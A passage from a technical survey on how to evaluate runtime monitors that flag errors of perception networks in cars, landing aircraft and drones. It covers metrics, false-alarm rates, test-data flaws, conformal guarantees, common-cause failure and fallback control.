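The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) averages over every threshold, including many that no engineer would choose. Suppose monitor A scores half of the detector's errors above every correct output but does not distinguish the other half from correct outputs. Monitor B scores every error above half of the correct outputs but does not distinguish the errors from the other half. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. At a false positive rate of 5%, A catches 52.5% of the errors and B catches 10%. If the detector is wrong on a tenth of all images, A's safety gain is 0.053 and B's is 0.010, while both have an availability cost of 0.045.

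AUROC also doesn't depend on how often the detector fails. A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% has an SG of 0.160 and an AC of 0.080 when the detector is wrong on 20% of images. When the detector is wrong on 1% of images, SG falls to 0.008 and AC rises to 0.099, so the monitor rejects about twelve correct outputs for every error it catches.

KGFP's AUROC was 0.93 on ordinary photographs and averaged 0.80 on the six unusual sets, but YOLOv8 found only 34% of the people in the unusual images that KGFP accepted. The AUROC shows that KGFP tended to rank the failures correctly, but it accepted many of them at the threshold Zimmermann and colleagues had set on ordinary photographs.

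Residual hazard can also mislead when reported alone. Dario and colleagues added noise to runway images and tested a monitor that compares brightness, saturation, entropy and the share of edge pixels with the training data. Under the lightest noise, the detector was wrong on 31.9% of the images and the monitor caught every error, so the residual hazard was zero. But the monitor rejected 99.8% of all images, including nearly all those the detector got right, which gave it an availability cost of 0.679.

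### What counts as a failure

All of these measures depend on when an output counts as wrong. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of criterion can matter. The next stage of its landing system crops the image to the detector's box and looks for the runway's corners. The position estimate becomes unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible, so the box has to contain the whole runway. Intersection over union (IoU) does not measure whether it does. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the runway box drawn 20 pixels too far to the right counts as correct, even though it cuts off the runway's left edge.

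Under the usual overlap rule, a YOLOv5 runway detector had a mean average precision of 96.88 out of 100. When the predicted box also had to contain the whole runway, the score fell to 0.77. The choice of rule would greatly change the measured accuracy of any monitor attached to this detector. The detector makes few errors under the overlap rule, so most alarms would probably be false, but it makes so many under the containment rule that a monitor that always raised an alarm would almost always be right.

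Person detectors raise another problem, because one image can contain both successes and failures. Dario and colleagues count an image as wrong if it contains any error, and Zimmermann and colleagues count it as wrong if the detector misses any person. Labelling whole images this way makes little difference when each test image contains exactly one runway. But if a detector misses each person with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, it fails on 5% of images with one person and on 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of images with twenty. Whether an image is labelled wrong then depends largely on how crowded the scene is. An image with one missed person also gets the same label as an image with nineteen.

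A third choice is how much weight to give each error. Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit of 30 is worse than mistaking a limit of 30 for one of 20, and that an undetected pedestrian on the pavement may not be in danger. Distance also affects how serious an error is. Suppose a detector misses nine people at 100 metres and one at 15, and the car needs 40 metres to stop. Monitor A catches the nine distant misses, and monitor B catches only the near one. A therefore catches 90% of the misses and B catches 10%. If each distant miss carries a twentieth of the hazard of the near one, the total hazard is 9 × 0.05 + 1 = 1.45, of which A removes 31% and B removes 69%. The weight of a twentieth is a judgement that a safety analysis would have to justify, but counting every person equally is also a judgement.

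An alarm can even create danger. Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. A network proposes circular landing zones from a low-resolution image, and the monitor examines each zone at full resolution and rejects those that contain roads or buildings. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on the zones it judged, but only a third when scored on where the drone would land (safety gain 0.108, residual hazard 0.212), because rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with a worse one. In their simulation of a braking car, the availability cost rose from 0.065 to 0.800 when they measured accidents and lost driving time instead of images the network got wrong, because one alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

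### A monitor that only recognises crowds

A monitor can look far better than it is because of which images it accepts. Suppose a detector is tested on 100 images. Ninety show one person each, and the detector finds 86 of those 90 people. The other ten show twenty people each, and it finds 120 of those 200. Its overall recall is 206/290, or 71%. If a monitor rejects the ten crowded images, recall on the accepted images rises to 86/90, or 96%.

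This monitor has learned only to recognise crowds. It catches none of the four lone people the detector missed. In a car, it would raise an alarm at every busy crossing but not when the detector misses a single pedestrian on an otherwise empty road.

The per-image measures do not reveal the problem. If the detector misses someone in each crowded image, 14 images count as wrong, and the monitor flags ten of them with no false alarms. Its SG is 0.10, its RH is 0.04 and its AC is zero. Its AUROC is 0.86, although it cannot distinguish the four failures on lone pedestrians from the 86 successes.

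Two more figures would make the weakness clear. The first is the share of people, as well as images, that the monitor rejects. It rejects 10% of the images, but these contain 69% of the people, including 120 whom the detector had found. The second is the score of a trivial baseline, such as rejecting every image in which the detector reports more than five people. If this baseline does as well as the monitor, training the monitor has added nothing.

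KGFP's results include neither figure. Its test set of ordinary photographs contains 10,777 people in 2,693 images, an average of four per image, so crowding could explain part of its rise in recall. Crowding probably does not explain all of it, because DINO's description of a whole image should reflect roughly how crowded the scene is, yet the monitor that used only this description did much worse. A comparison with a simple count of boxes would show how much crowding explains, with little extra work.

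Researchers in selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, already report the share of inputs the model accepts (coverage) and the error rate on those inputs (selective risk). Plotting one against the other shows how much of the improvement comes from rejecting more inputs. Guerin and colleagues object that these two figures leave out the harm a wrong rejection can do, as in the drone case.

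### False alarms when errors are rare

Test sets usually contain far more errors than a well-designed car should make. This affects how many alarms are right. Let e be the detector's error rate, r the monitor's recall and a its false positive rate. The monitor's precision is

precision = e × r / ( e × r + (1 − e) × a )

If a detector makes errors on 1% of images (e), and the monitor catches 90% of those errors (r) and raises false alarms on 5% of the other images (a), then in 10,000 images the monitor catches 90 of 100 errors and raises 495 false alarms. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or 15%, are correct. The table applies the same monitor to three detectors in a car that processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour.

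| Detector error rate | True alarms per hour | False alarms per hour | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,240 | 1,620 | 67% |
| 1% | 324 | 1,782 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 32 | 1,798 | 1.8% |

A better detector therefore makes the same monitor look worse. At a detector error rate of 1%, the monitor's false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% for half of its alarms to be right. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Ferreira and colleagues call it misleading on unbalanced data, because a monitor that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate when the detector is wrong on 1% of images.

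Researchers often use a false positive rate of 5% as a reference point. For example, one measure that Ferreira and colleagues list is the share of errors a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of valid inputs. In a car, this setting produces about 1,800 false alarms an hour before any filtering over time.

A filter that waits for three alarms in a row delays a warning by 0.2 seconds, or 4 metres at 20 metres per second. How many false alarms it removes depends on whether they are independent from one image to the next. If they were, the chance of three in a row would be 0.05³, and the car would have four or five such runs an hour. But false alarms tend to come in groups, because the poster or shadow that confuses the monitor stays in view. If each cause lasts for two seconds, or 20 images, the 1,800 false alarms an hour come from 90 episodes, and the filter removes hardly any of them. The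 car would still have a false alarm every 40 seconds on average. Only a test on continuous video can show which case applies.

### Faults in the test data

According to Ferreira and colleagues, most studies of shifted data add artificial changes to ordinary test images. This takes little effort and produces many failures, but the result depends heavily on the change. Dario and colleagues' monitor caught all of the detector's errors under noise, but only about 16% under medium "frosted" blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass. Noise is an easy test for this monitor because it alters the image properties that the monitor measures, so a developer who tested only with noise would have greatly overestimated how well the monitor catches errors.

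Choosing a threshold by its test results can also make a monitor look more accurate than it is. Suppose a monitor's true recall is 50% and the test set contains 20 detector errors. The measured recall will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. If developers try 30 equally good versions whose results vary independently, the best one will appear to catch about 73% of errors, but its expected recall on new data is still 50%. This effect may have inflated the results in Guérin's comparison of six monitors, which chose thresholds in hindsight, but it does not apply to KGFP's threshold.

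Some developers derive the threshold from a formula instead. The three-standard-deviation rule relies on a normal distribution, which a neuron's values may not follow. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. The inequality guarantees that at least 1 − 1/3² ≈ 89% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean, so a monitor with this threshold could raise an alarm on up to 11% of ordinary values.

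Near-identical images in the training and test data make a detector and its monitor look more reliable than they are. Successive video frames differ by a few pixels, so a random split puts a close copy of many test images into the training set. The detector does well on these test images, and a monitor that measures distance from the training data measures only a small distance for them. Dario and colleagues prevented this by splitting their development data by runway, with 22 runways for training and five others for validation. The equivalent for a car would be to keep all images from each drive, or better, each city, in the same set.

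Unknown inputs are the hardest to sample. The test that gave pictures of clothing to a network for handwritten digits included no other unknowns, and the researchers who ran it describe it as a counterexample to principled data collection. Collections meant to contain only unknown objects often contain known ones too, as He and colleagues found for YOLO. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a set of 3.1 million industrial images, gives the example of aeroplanes in pictures meant to show only sky. It also warns that a model's pretraining data may include images like those in the test, which inflates the model's score.

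*FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) identifies a more serious gap in tests of object detectors. The standard measures score only the boxes that a detector draws, so when it draws no box around an unknown object, the benchmark records neither a success nor a failure. For example, a car's detector could treat a sofa on the motorway as empty road, and the benchmark would not record the error.

Unknown objects that appear in a dataset by accident may be harder to recognise as unknown than those in purpose-built collections. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) searched the validation images of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, for pictures that belong to none of those classes. Experts compared each candidate with all the similar classes and kept 655 images. With thresholds set to accept 95% of known images, every tested combination of classifier and monitor also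 accepted at least 51% of these unknown ones.

### Testing against the operating domain

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, argue that developers should derive the test from a safety requirement and not from a benchmark. Let A be the set of inputs that the monitor accepts and D the set of inputs within the ODD. One requirement is that A lies entirely inside D:

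A ⊆ D

One requirement is that the monitor accepts only inputs inside the operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD excludes snow, a single accepted image of a snowy road shows that the monitor doesn't meet this requirement. A separate requirement is that the network's error rate on the inputs the monitor accepts stays below a fixed limit. Developers can check the two requirements independently.

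Cheng and colleagues contrast this with calibration, a popular measure of whether confidence matches accuracy. A network is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are right. It is still wrong on the other 30%, so good calibration is not evidence that errors are rare enough. Counting the errors among accepted inputs would measure this directly.

Testing the first requirement takes natural images from outside the ODD, which projects usually avoid collecting. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a carmaker first sell its cameras as part of a driver-assistance feature. Owners would drive in all reasonable conditions, and the fleet could record images for a year before the company introduces automated driving with a narrower ODD. The ODD must also be defined by conditions visible in an image. If it is limited to Munich, a monitor that uses only images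 can hardly distinguish a street there from one in another German city.

### What a perfect test result proves

Even a year of recordings contains few examples of rare failures, so a monitor may catch all of them by luck. Cheng and colleagues propose statistical hypothesis tests, which link the strength of a claim about the monitor's accuracy to the number of samples. Even the simplest case requires many samples.

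Suppose a test contains n independent detector failures and the monitor catches every one. If it really misses a share p of such failures, the probability of this perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a monitor catches all n failures in a test, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.00. The bound is about 10% after 30 failures and 1% after 300. A single missed alarm raises it to about 4.7/n.

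Here n is the number of failures, not images. If the detector is wrong on 1% of independent images, developers need about 30,000 images to obtain 300 failures, and a more accurate detector requires even more. Developers can obtain failures from fewer images by corrupting them, but the bound then applies only to failures under those corruptions.

The failures must also be independent. If 300 failed frames come from 15 encounters with pedestrians, and the monitor's verdict rarely changes within an encounter, n is closer to 15. The upper bound is then about 18% instead of 1%.

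The same reasoning applies to time if the errors that the monitor misses occur independently at a constant rate. After n hours without a missed error, the upper bound on their rate, with 95% confidence, is 3/n per hour. A fleet would therefore have to drive three million hours without a missed error to show that they happen less than once in a million hours. Strictly, the count starts again when developers change the detector, because the earlier hours tested the monitor with the old one.

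### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee without assuming any particular shape for the error distribution. Zouzou and colleagues use it to enlarge runway boxes so that they contain the whole runway often enough. On calibration images, they measure how far each side of the detector's box falls short of the true box. They then move each side outwards by a margin that would have been enough in most of those cases.

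Zouzou and colleagues set a target of 70%, which allows a failure rate of α = 0.3. Since any of the four sides can fail, each side gets a quarter of α, or 7.5%. The formula that sets the threshold for reference images also applies here, so with 999 calibration images, k = ⌈0.925 × 1,000⌉ = 925. If the 925th smallest shortfall on the left is 12 pixels, the program moves every left edge outwards by 12 pixels. On the test images, between 73.9% and 77.1% of the enlarged boxes contained the runway, depending on the detector and the type of margin. They attribute the excess over 70% to the cautious way of dividing α among the sides. The average margins were 7 to 12 pixels. With a fixed margin in pixels, YOLOv5's score under the containment rule rose from 0.77 to 56.86, while its ordinary score fell from 96.88 to 92.67.

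The guarantee covers only boxes that the program has paired with a real runway, so it does not apply when the detector misses the runway and there is no box to enlarge. The guarantee is also an average over all images. With a target of 70%, the box could cut off part of the runway in every frame of three landings out of ten, as long as it contained the whole runway in the other seven.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability. A change of conditions breaks this assumption. For example, margins calibrated on clear-weather images may be too small in haze, where runway edges are harder to locate. Zouzou and colleagues state that the guarantee relies on calibration data that match the conditions of use. A novelty monitor could watch for such changes, but the guarantee would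 then depend on how often that monitor missed them.

A less visible problem is that images from the same runway resemble one another. A developer who calibrates with 1,500 images from five runways and then lands on a sixth therefore has a sample of five runways, not 1,500 independent cases. A sound method would record the worst shortfall for each runway and apply the formula to those five numbers. For a 90% guarantee, k would be ⌈0.9 × 6⌉ = 6, but there are only five shortfalls, so no finite margin provides the guarantee. The developer would need at least nine runways for 90%, and 999 for 99.9%.

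## Does adding knowledge beat data alone, and at what cost?

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues compared a written rule with data-driven monitors by running them all on their runway detector with the same images. This is the fairest way to compare them.

### Three monitors on one runway detector

The experiment used LARD, a public set of runway images taken from the viewpoint of a landing aircraft. The written limits are those of the approach cone, which limits distance, descent angle and roll. The cone also allows a sideways angle of up to 4 degrees from the runway's centreline, a nose-down pitch of up to 8 degrees and a yaw (turn to either side) of up to 10 degrees.

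The researchers trained the detector, a small YOLOv5 network, only on the 64% of training images that lay inside the cone. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images from 79 runways it had not seen. Each image showed one runway.

The operational design domain (ODD) monitor uses written knowledge. It compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the six limits of the cone. The other two monitors learn from data. The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejects an image if its brightness or any of three other properties is extreme compared with the training images. The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor applies box abstraction to the network's internal values for each runway it detects.

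Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The table gives the errors caught (safety gain), errors missed (residual hazard) and correct outputs rejected (availability cost) as shares of all images. The last column, calculated here rather than taken from the paper, gives the safety gain a monitor would achieve by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Gain from random rejection |
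|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

For example, the ODD monitor rejected 0.046 + 0.159 = 0.205, or 20.5%, of the images. Rejecting the same share of images at random would catch about 20.5% of the errors, for a safety gain of 0.205 × 0.202 = 0.041.

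The ODD monitor caught errors in about 102 images, compared with 92 expected by chance. The OOD monitor caught 91, compared with 85. The standard deviation from random variation is seven or eight errors, so neither result is clearly better than chance. The OMS monitor caught about 88, compared with 47 expected by chance, a difference far larger than this variation. Images of the same runway resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is larger for all three.

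The three monitors together roughly halved the residual hazard, from 0.202 to 0.105, but they wrongly rejected 31.1% of all images. They accepted only 59% of the images, and the detector was wrong on 17.7% of those. The OMS monitor alone wrongly rejected about a fifth as many images, and the detector was wrong on 18.1% of the images it accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems.

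They also argue that the monitors complement one another, because the combined gain of 0.097 is close to the sum of the separate gains, 0.127. But three independent monitors that rejected images at random, at the same rates, would show a similar pattern, with a combined gain of 0.086. The pattern therefore shows mainly that the monitors reject different images.

The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The detector's recall of 78.1% means it missed the runway in 21.9% of the images, yet the paper counts only 20.2% as wrong. This 1.7-point gap is larger than the ODD monitor's lead over chance.

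### What the written limits are for

The ODD monitor gained so little because the detector worked almost as well outside the cone as inside it. The detector was wrong on 22% of the images outside and 20% of those inside (calculated from the table).

This is not an argument against ODD rules, because they exist to enforce a specification. If an aircraft descends at 5 degrees, the detector may still find the runway, but its developers did not design the system for that approach. Rejecting the image adds to the availability cost, even though the monitor worked as intended. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which Torens and colleagues discuss, calls for systems that can monitor whether their inputs stay within the specified limits.

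The experiment also tested only part of the ODD. LARD has no weather data, so the monitor checked position and attitude but could not enforce the ban on fog and rain.

Operating limits made a much larger difference for the air taxi's person detector. They raised its recall from 0.51 to 0.87, whereas random rejection would have left it at about 0.51. The gain was probably this large because some test flights went far beyond the limits. One flew at 80 metres when the limit was 50, and two tilted the camera by 45 degrees when the limit was 10.

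### Corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then altered the 2,212 test images with five types of corruption at three severity levels. The ODD monitor could not detect these changes because the aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same. The table gives the results at medium severity, converted into shares of the detector's wrong and correct outputs.

| Corruption | Detector wrong | OOD: errors caught | OOD: correct outputs rejected | OMS: errors caught | OMS: correct outputs rejected |
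|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 45% | 99% | 98% | 28% | 16% |
| Defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Noise | 60% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 37% |

The ranking of the data-driven monitors reversed on the corrupted images. On ordinary images, only the OMS monitor had been clearly better than chance, but the OOD monitor now caught far more errors. Across all 15 corrupted sets, it caught 82% of the errors but also rejected 71% of the correct outputs, and in five sets it rejected every image. It detected that the images were unusual but barely distinguished the detector's errors from its correct outputs.

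Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable here because such corruptions are rare in practice. For fog, it is also justified because the written ODD excludes fog. The ODD monitor had no weather data to enforce that rule, but the OOD monitor partly enforced it using the image, so a data-driven monitor can help enforce a written limit.

Under medium noise, the OMS monitor did worse than random rejection, flagging 37% of the correct outputs but only 6% of the wrong ones. One likely explanation is that the monitor can only check runways that the detector reports. If noise hides the runway, the detector may draw no box, leaving the monitor with nothing to check.

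### Few other direct comparisons

Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 compare written rules with data-driven monitors in this way. Torens and colleagues tested both operating limits and image statistics, but on different flights and against different problems. Zimmermann and colleagues compared their foundation-model monitor only with monitors that learn from data.

A third study, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025), falls between the two approaches. Its monitor describes driving conditions in terms people understand, such as weather, time of day and contrast, but an algorithm learned the monitor's rules from 6,127 images. A typical rule links conditions similar to a clear day on a city street to reliable detection.

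The researchers compared this monitor with a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier, a neural network and a random monitor. Its availability cost was the lowest of the five, at 0.014, but its safety gain was 0.018 and its residual hazard was 0.397, so it caught about 4% of the detector's errors. The researchers conclude that the monitor can improve safety by reducing residual hazard, but when they counted only dangerous misses, such as a stopped car ahead, it caught none and its safety gain was zero.

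The results table is also inconsistent. Safety gain and residual hazard must add up to the detector's error rate, which should be the same for every monitor, but their sum ranges from 0.396 to 0.475. The random monitor appears to flag 51% of wrong outputs and 39% of correct ones, although it should flag both at the same rate. Small differences between the monitors in this study are therefore unreliable.

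Human knowledge helped most clearly in a 2023 test by Schwaiger and colleagues, where body-part detectors caught far more of the people that a person detector had missed than a second person detector did. The knowledge was in the body-part labels, so a developer would have to pay for annotation to get the same benefit.

### Coverage and false alarms

In the runway experiment, 77% of the detector's errors occurred within the written limits, where the ODD monitor cannot catch them. Data-driven monitors can have gaps just as large. *TRIM* (2026), which describes a monitor for lidar detectors, points out that a check on confidence scores can't reveal an object if the detector produces no candidate detection for it.

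Written rules can cause false alarms when they leave out distinctions that matter. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an emergency braking system that relies on a laser. The car should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle, and the system cannot distinguish the two from a simple laser signal. A rule to stop for every obstacle would be cautious but make the car much less useful.

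Developers can adjust the threshold of a data-driven monitor more freely, but the threshold may not suit new data. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example cut-off for each of their four image properties. Even if the monitor cut 1% from both ends of each distribution, it would reject at most 8% of the training images. However, it rejected 19% of ordinary images of new runways, probably because the 22 training runways did not represent the other 79 well enough.

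### Labels and maintenance

An engineer can write a limit on height or descent angle without labelling any images, but needs labels to test whether it helps. Data-driven monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs need only the training data, while those that predict errors need labelled failures, which become harder to collect as the detector improves.

Salvi and colleagues needed a different kind of label because their monitor uses descriptions of the weather, scene and time of day. They had to discard 1,247 of 10,000 images because their descriptions were undefined. In a moving car, another component would have to supply these descriptions, and its mistakes could cause errors in the monitor's output.

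Rules take work to write and maintain. The air taxi's monitor depends on height limits, a terrain map and four overlapping flight zones, so a new landing site needs a new map and new zones. The team also interviewed perception experts to choose the image properties for its OOD monitor, so even a data-driven monitor can depend on human knowledge.

Learned monitors need maintenance too. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), an OOD alarm can lead developers to retrain both the detector and its monitor. They may also have to revise the safety case (the written argument that the system is safe enough), including the operational design domain (ODD).

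Replacing the detector affects each type of monitor differently. A rule about the size of a person or the angle of an approach still applies. A monitor based on image statistics also remains usable if the new detector was trained on the same images. But developers have to rebuild a box-abstraction monitor, because the new network's internal values have different meanings. A monitor trained on the old detector's failures needs examples of the new detector's failures. Developers also have to retest every monitor, because the new detector will make different mistakes. Salvi and colleagues designed their monitor to learn from one new example at a time, which could make updates easier.

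### Explaining an alarm

An operator can often see what to correct when a monitor checks a written limit. If the monitor reports that an air taxi is at 80 metres and the limit is 50, the pilot can descend. An unusually low share of edge pixels suggests blur, perhaps from a dirty lens. A box-abstraction alarm shows only that some of the network's internal values are outside their usual range, so a pilot cannot tell from it what to correct.

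Under EASA's guidance, users should receive information about unsafe conditions early enough to act. In the air-taxi design, a warning light comes on when an image falls outside the ODD. A counter shows the number of such images in total and in the last 30 seconds, which helps the pilot tell a brief problem from a lasting one.

But a readable rule does not necessarily explain a failure. One rule that Salvi and colleagues' algorithm learned excludes overcast city streets in daytime at particular values of brightness, contrast and clearness, without explaining why the detector fails there. The rule also lists a single value for each property, so an engineer has to decide how similar a new image must be for the rule to apply. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that one example may represent a whole group of conditions poorly.

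### Run time

The runway system runs its ODD and OOD monitors before the detector, so it can reject an image without processing it further. The ODD check needs only a few comparisons. The OMS monitor needs the detector's output, so it runs afterward. Dario and colleagues do not report how long any of the monitors took.

Adding knowledge does not necessarily make a monitor slow. Checking temporal logic rules can take microseconds, while the vision-language driving monitor typically needed most of a minute. The time available depends on the vehicle. A car approaching a pedestrian cannot wait a few seconds for a result, but Torens and colleagues note that their aircraft could hover over a landing area for that long to examine it several times. Their detector processes up to 15 images a second.

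### When the detector and monitor fail together

A monitor is most useful when it works where the detector fails. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians, and a monitor with its own network misses 10%. If these failures are independent, 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2% of pedestrians go undetected by both. But if the monitor misses 60% of the people whom the detector misses, both miss 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2%, six times as many. The monitor's overall miss rate is still 10% if it misses about 9% of the people whom the detector finds.

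Engineers call this common-cause failure when a single condition, such as darkness, makes both systems fail. The correlation ρ between the two kinds of failure measures how strongly they go together. If the detector fails with probability p and the monitor with probability q, the probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = pq + ρ √( p(1 − p) q(1 − q) )

With p = 0.02 and q = 0.10, a correlation of only 0.24 raises the joint miss rate from 0.2% to 1.2%.

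*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) measured how strongly the errors of small image classifiers were correlated. For pairs of networks trained on the same data, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate data lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66, while changing the network design made almost no difference. If two networks are each wrong on 2% of inputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.57, both are wrong on about 1.2% of inputs, compared with 0.04% if their errors were independent.

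The correlation was much lower, about 0.24, when five networks each viewed a three-dimensional digit from a different angle. This suggests that a monitor benefits more from different information than from a different network design. The evidence is indirect because the networks classified simple images and made far more errors than a safety-critical detector should. The researchers did not test real combinations of cameras, lidar and radar.

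They also tried training the networks to make different mistakes. A mild version raised a pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point. A strong version lowered the correlation below 0.3, but the individual networks' average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

Proving that failures are nearly independent takes a lot of data. If two networks are each wrong on 1% of inputs, independence would mean a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The actual rate would be close to that only if the correlation between their failures were about 0.01 or less, which would take roughly 27,000 independent samples to show. Testing the pair directly would take about 30,000 samples without a joint failure, so arguing from independence saves little testing.

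Bad conditions can make different models fail on the same inputs. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tested 14 models that combine text, images and other inputs. It measured how much each pair's failures overlap by dividing the number of examples both models got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The average rose from 0.17 on clean inputs to 0.49 under the strongest corruption. Some increase would occur even if the failures were independent, because overlap increases with the failure rate. Two independent models that each fail on 10% of examples would have an expected overlap of about 0.05, and two that each fail on half would have 0.33. The models tested were reasoning models, so the figures do not apply directly to object detectors.

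A written rule shares no training data with the detector, but it can depend on the same measurements. If a height check uses the detector's distance estimate, an error in that estimate can make a wrong box look plausible. Shared hardware can also cause the detector and its monitors to fail together. In the air-taxi flights, the detector and both monitors ran on one onboard computer, so a computer failure could have stopped all three. Torens and colleagues note that independent hardware is important for certification but leave it outside their study.

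*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) analyses a safety layer that uses information from the learned system it protects. The original design pairs the learned system with a simpler safety layer and assumes that this layer never fails within its verified domain. That assumption no longer holds once the safety layer accepts information from the learned system. The paper proves that the safety guarantee still applies if the information comes only from functions independent of the one being protected. For example, a layer that guards against missed obstacles could not rely on the obstacle detector's own bounding boxes.

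*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a way to measure shared errors between several object detectors. For each image, the method calculates the share of outputs that are errors common to all the detectors. The score is one minus the average of these shares, so 1 means no shared errors and an average of 5% gives 0.95. This score describes the best case, in which the system picks out the right answer whenever at least one detector has it. Developers have to count missed objects as errors, or a pedestrian whom every detector misses would not lower the score.

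The most direct way to account for common-cause failure is to test the monitor on the detector's real mistakes. The residual hazard in the runway experiment includes any tendency of the detector and monitors to fail together on the test images. A test with randomly injected errors does not capture that tendency, because the conditions that cause real mistakes may be absent. Multiplying two separately measured failure rates assumes the failures are independent, which can make a system look much safer than it is.

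## Does a better monitor make the whole system safer?

Testing a monitor on the detector's real mistakes shows how many the monitor misses, but not how many of those lead to a crash. Measuring that requires a closed-loop test, in which the vehicle acts on the detector's output and its movement changes what the camera sees next. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue for assessing whole systems, because a model's strong benchmark score does not establish that the system around it will fail safely.

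The timing of errors matters as well as their number. Suppose a detector processes 6,000 images in ten minutes and misses a pedestrian in ten of them, so it is right on 99.8% of the images. If those ten images are scattered, a tracker can fill in her position each time and the car drives no differently. If they are consecutive, the car has no record of her for one second, in which it travels 20 metres at a speed of 20 metres per second.

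A controller can also tolerate a network's errors. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann examined two networks that estimate an aircraft's position on the runway while it taxis. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made substantial errors on the opposite side. Both performed satisfactorily when steering a simulated aircraft, because the controller tolerated their errors. A monitor that raised an alarm at each error could have stopped the aircraft unnecessarily.

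### The delay before braking

A correct alarm can still come too late. The distance a car needs to stop is

distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres during a half-second delay before braking. Braking at 5 m/s² then takes another 40 metres. If a pedestrian is 45 metres away, a car that brakes at once stops 5 metres short of her. With the delay, it has only 35 metres left to brake and hits her at √(400 − 2 × 5 × 35) ≈ 7 metres per second, or about 25 km/h.

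Small delays can easily add up to half a second. At ten images a second, waiting for three alarms in a row takes 0.2 seconds. If the monitor needs 0.1 seconds to compute its result and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond, the total is 0.5 seconds. A test that scores each image separately does not penalize the monitor for this delay.

Handing control to a person usually takes longer. If a driver needs two seconds to look up, understand the scene and start braking, the car travels 40 metres before it slows and needs 80 metres in total to stop.

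An early alarm does not prevent a crash by itself. The diagnostic graph that flagged a missed deer seven seconds before impact was not connected to the brakes. Ferreira and colleagues point out that fault tolerance needs a recovery mechanism as well as error detection, and the recovery can create a new hazard. A delivery drone that lands whenever its monitor raises an alarm may come down on a busy road.

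### Keeping a safe fallback within reach

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) address this hazard in advance with a controller that moves the vehicle only in ways that leave a safe fallback available. The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which means it plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

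The method starts with a limit on perception error. If x is the vehicle's true state and x̂ is the network's estimate, the error is

e = x − x̂

and the estimate counts as reliable while e stays within a chosen limit. For a taxiing aircraft, Sinha and colleagues allowed a heading error of up to 7 degrees and a sideways error of up to 1.3 metres. A looser limit forces the controller to keep larger safety margins all the time, while a tighter one triggers the fallback more often.

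At each step, the controller computes two plans that begin with the same move. One continues the mission. The other, the fallback, ends in a recovery set, a group of states in which the vehicle stays safe without the network. The fallback must work for any perception error within the limit and any disturbance, such as wind, up to an assumed maximum. It uses only measurements that do not depend on the network, such as wheel speed. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the vehicle follows the fallback it has already computed, which does not use the bad estimate.

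In symbols, X_R is a recovery set if

f(x, π(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R

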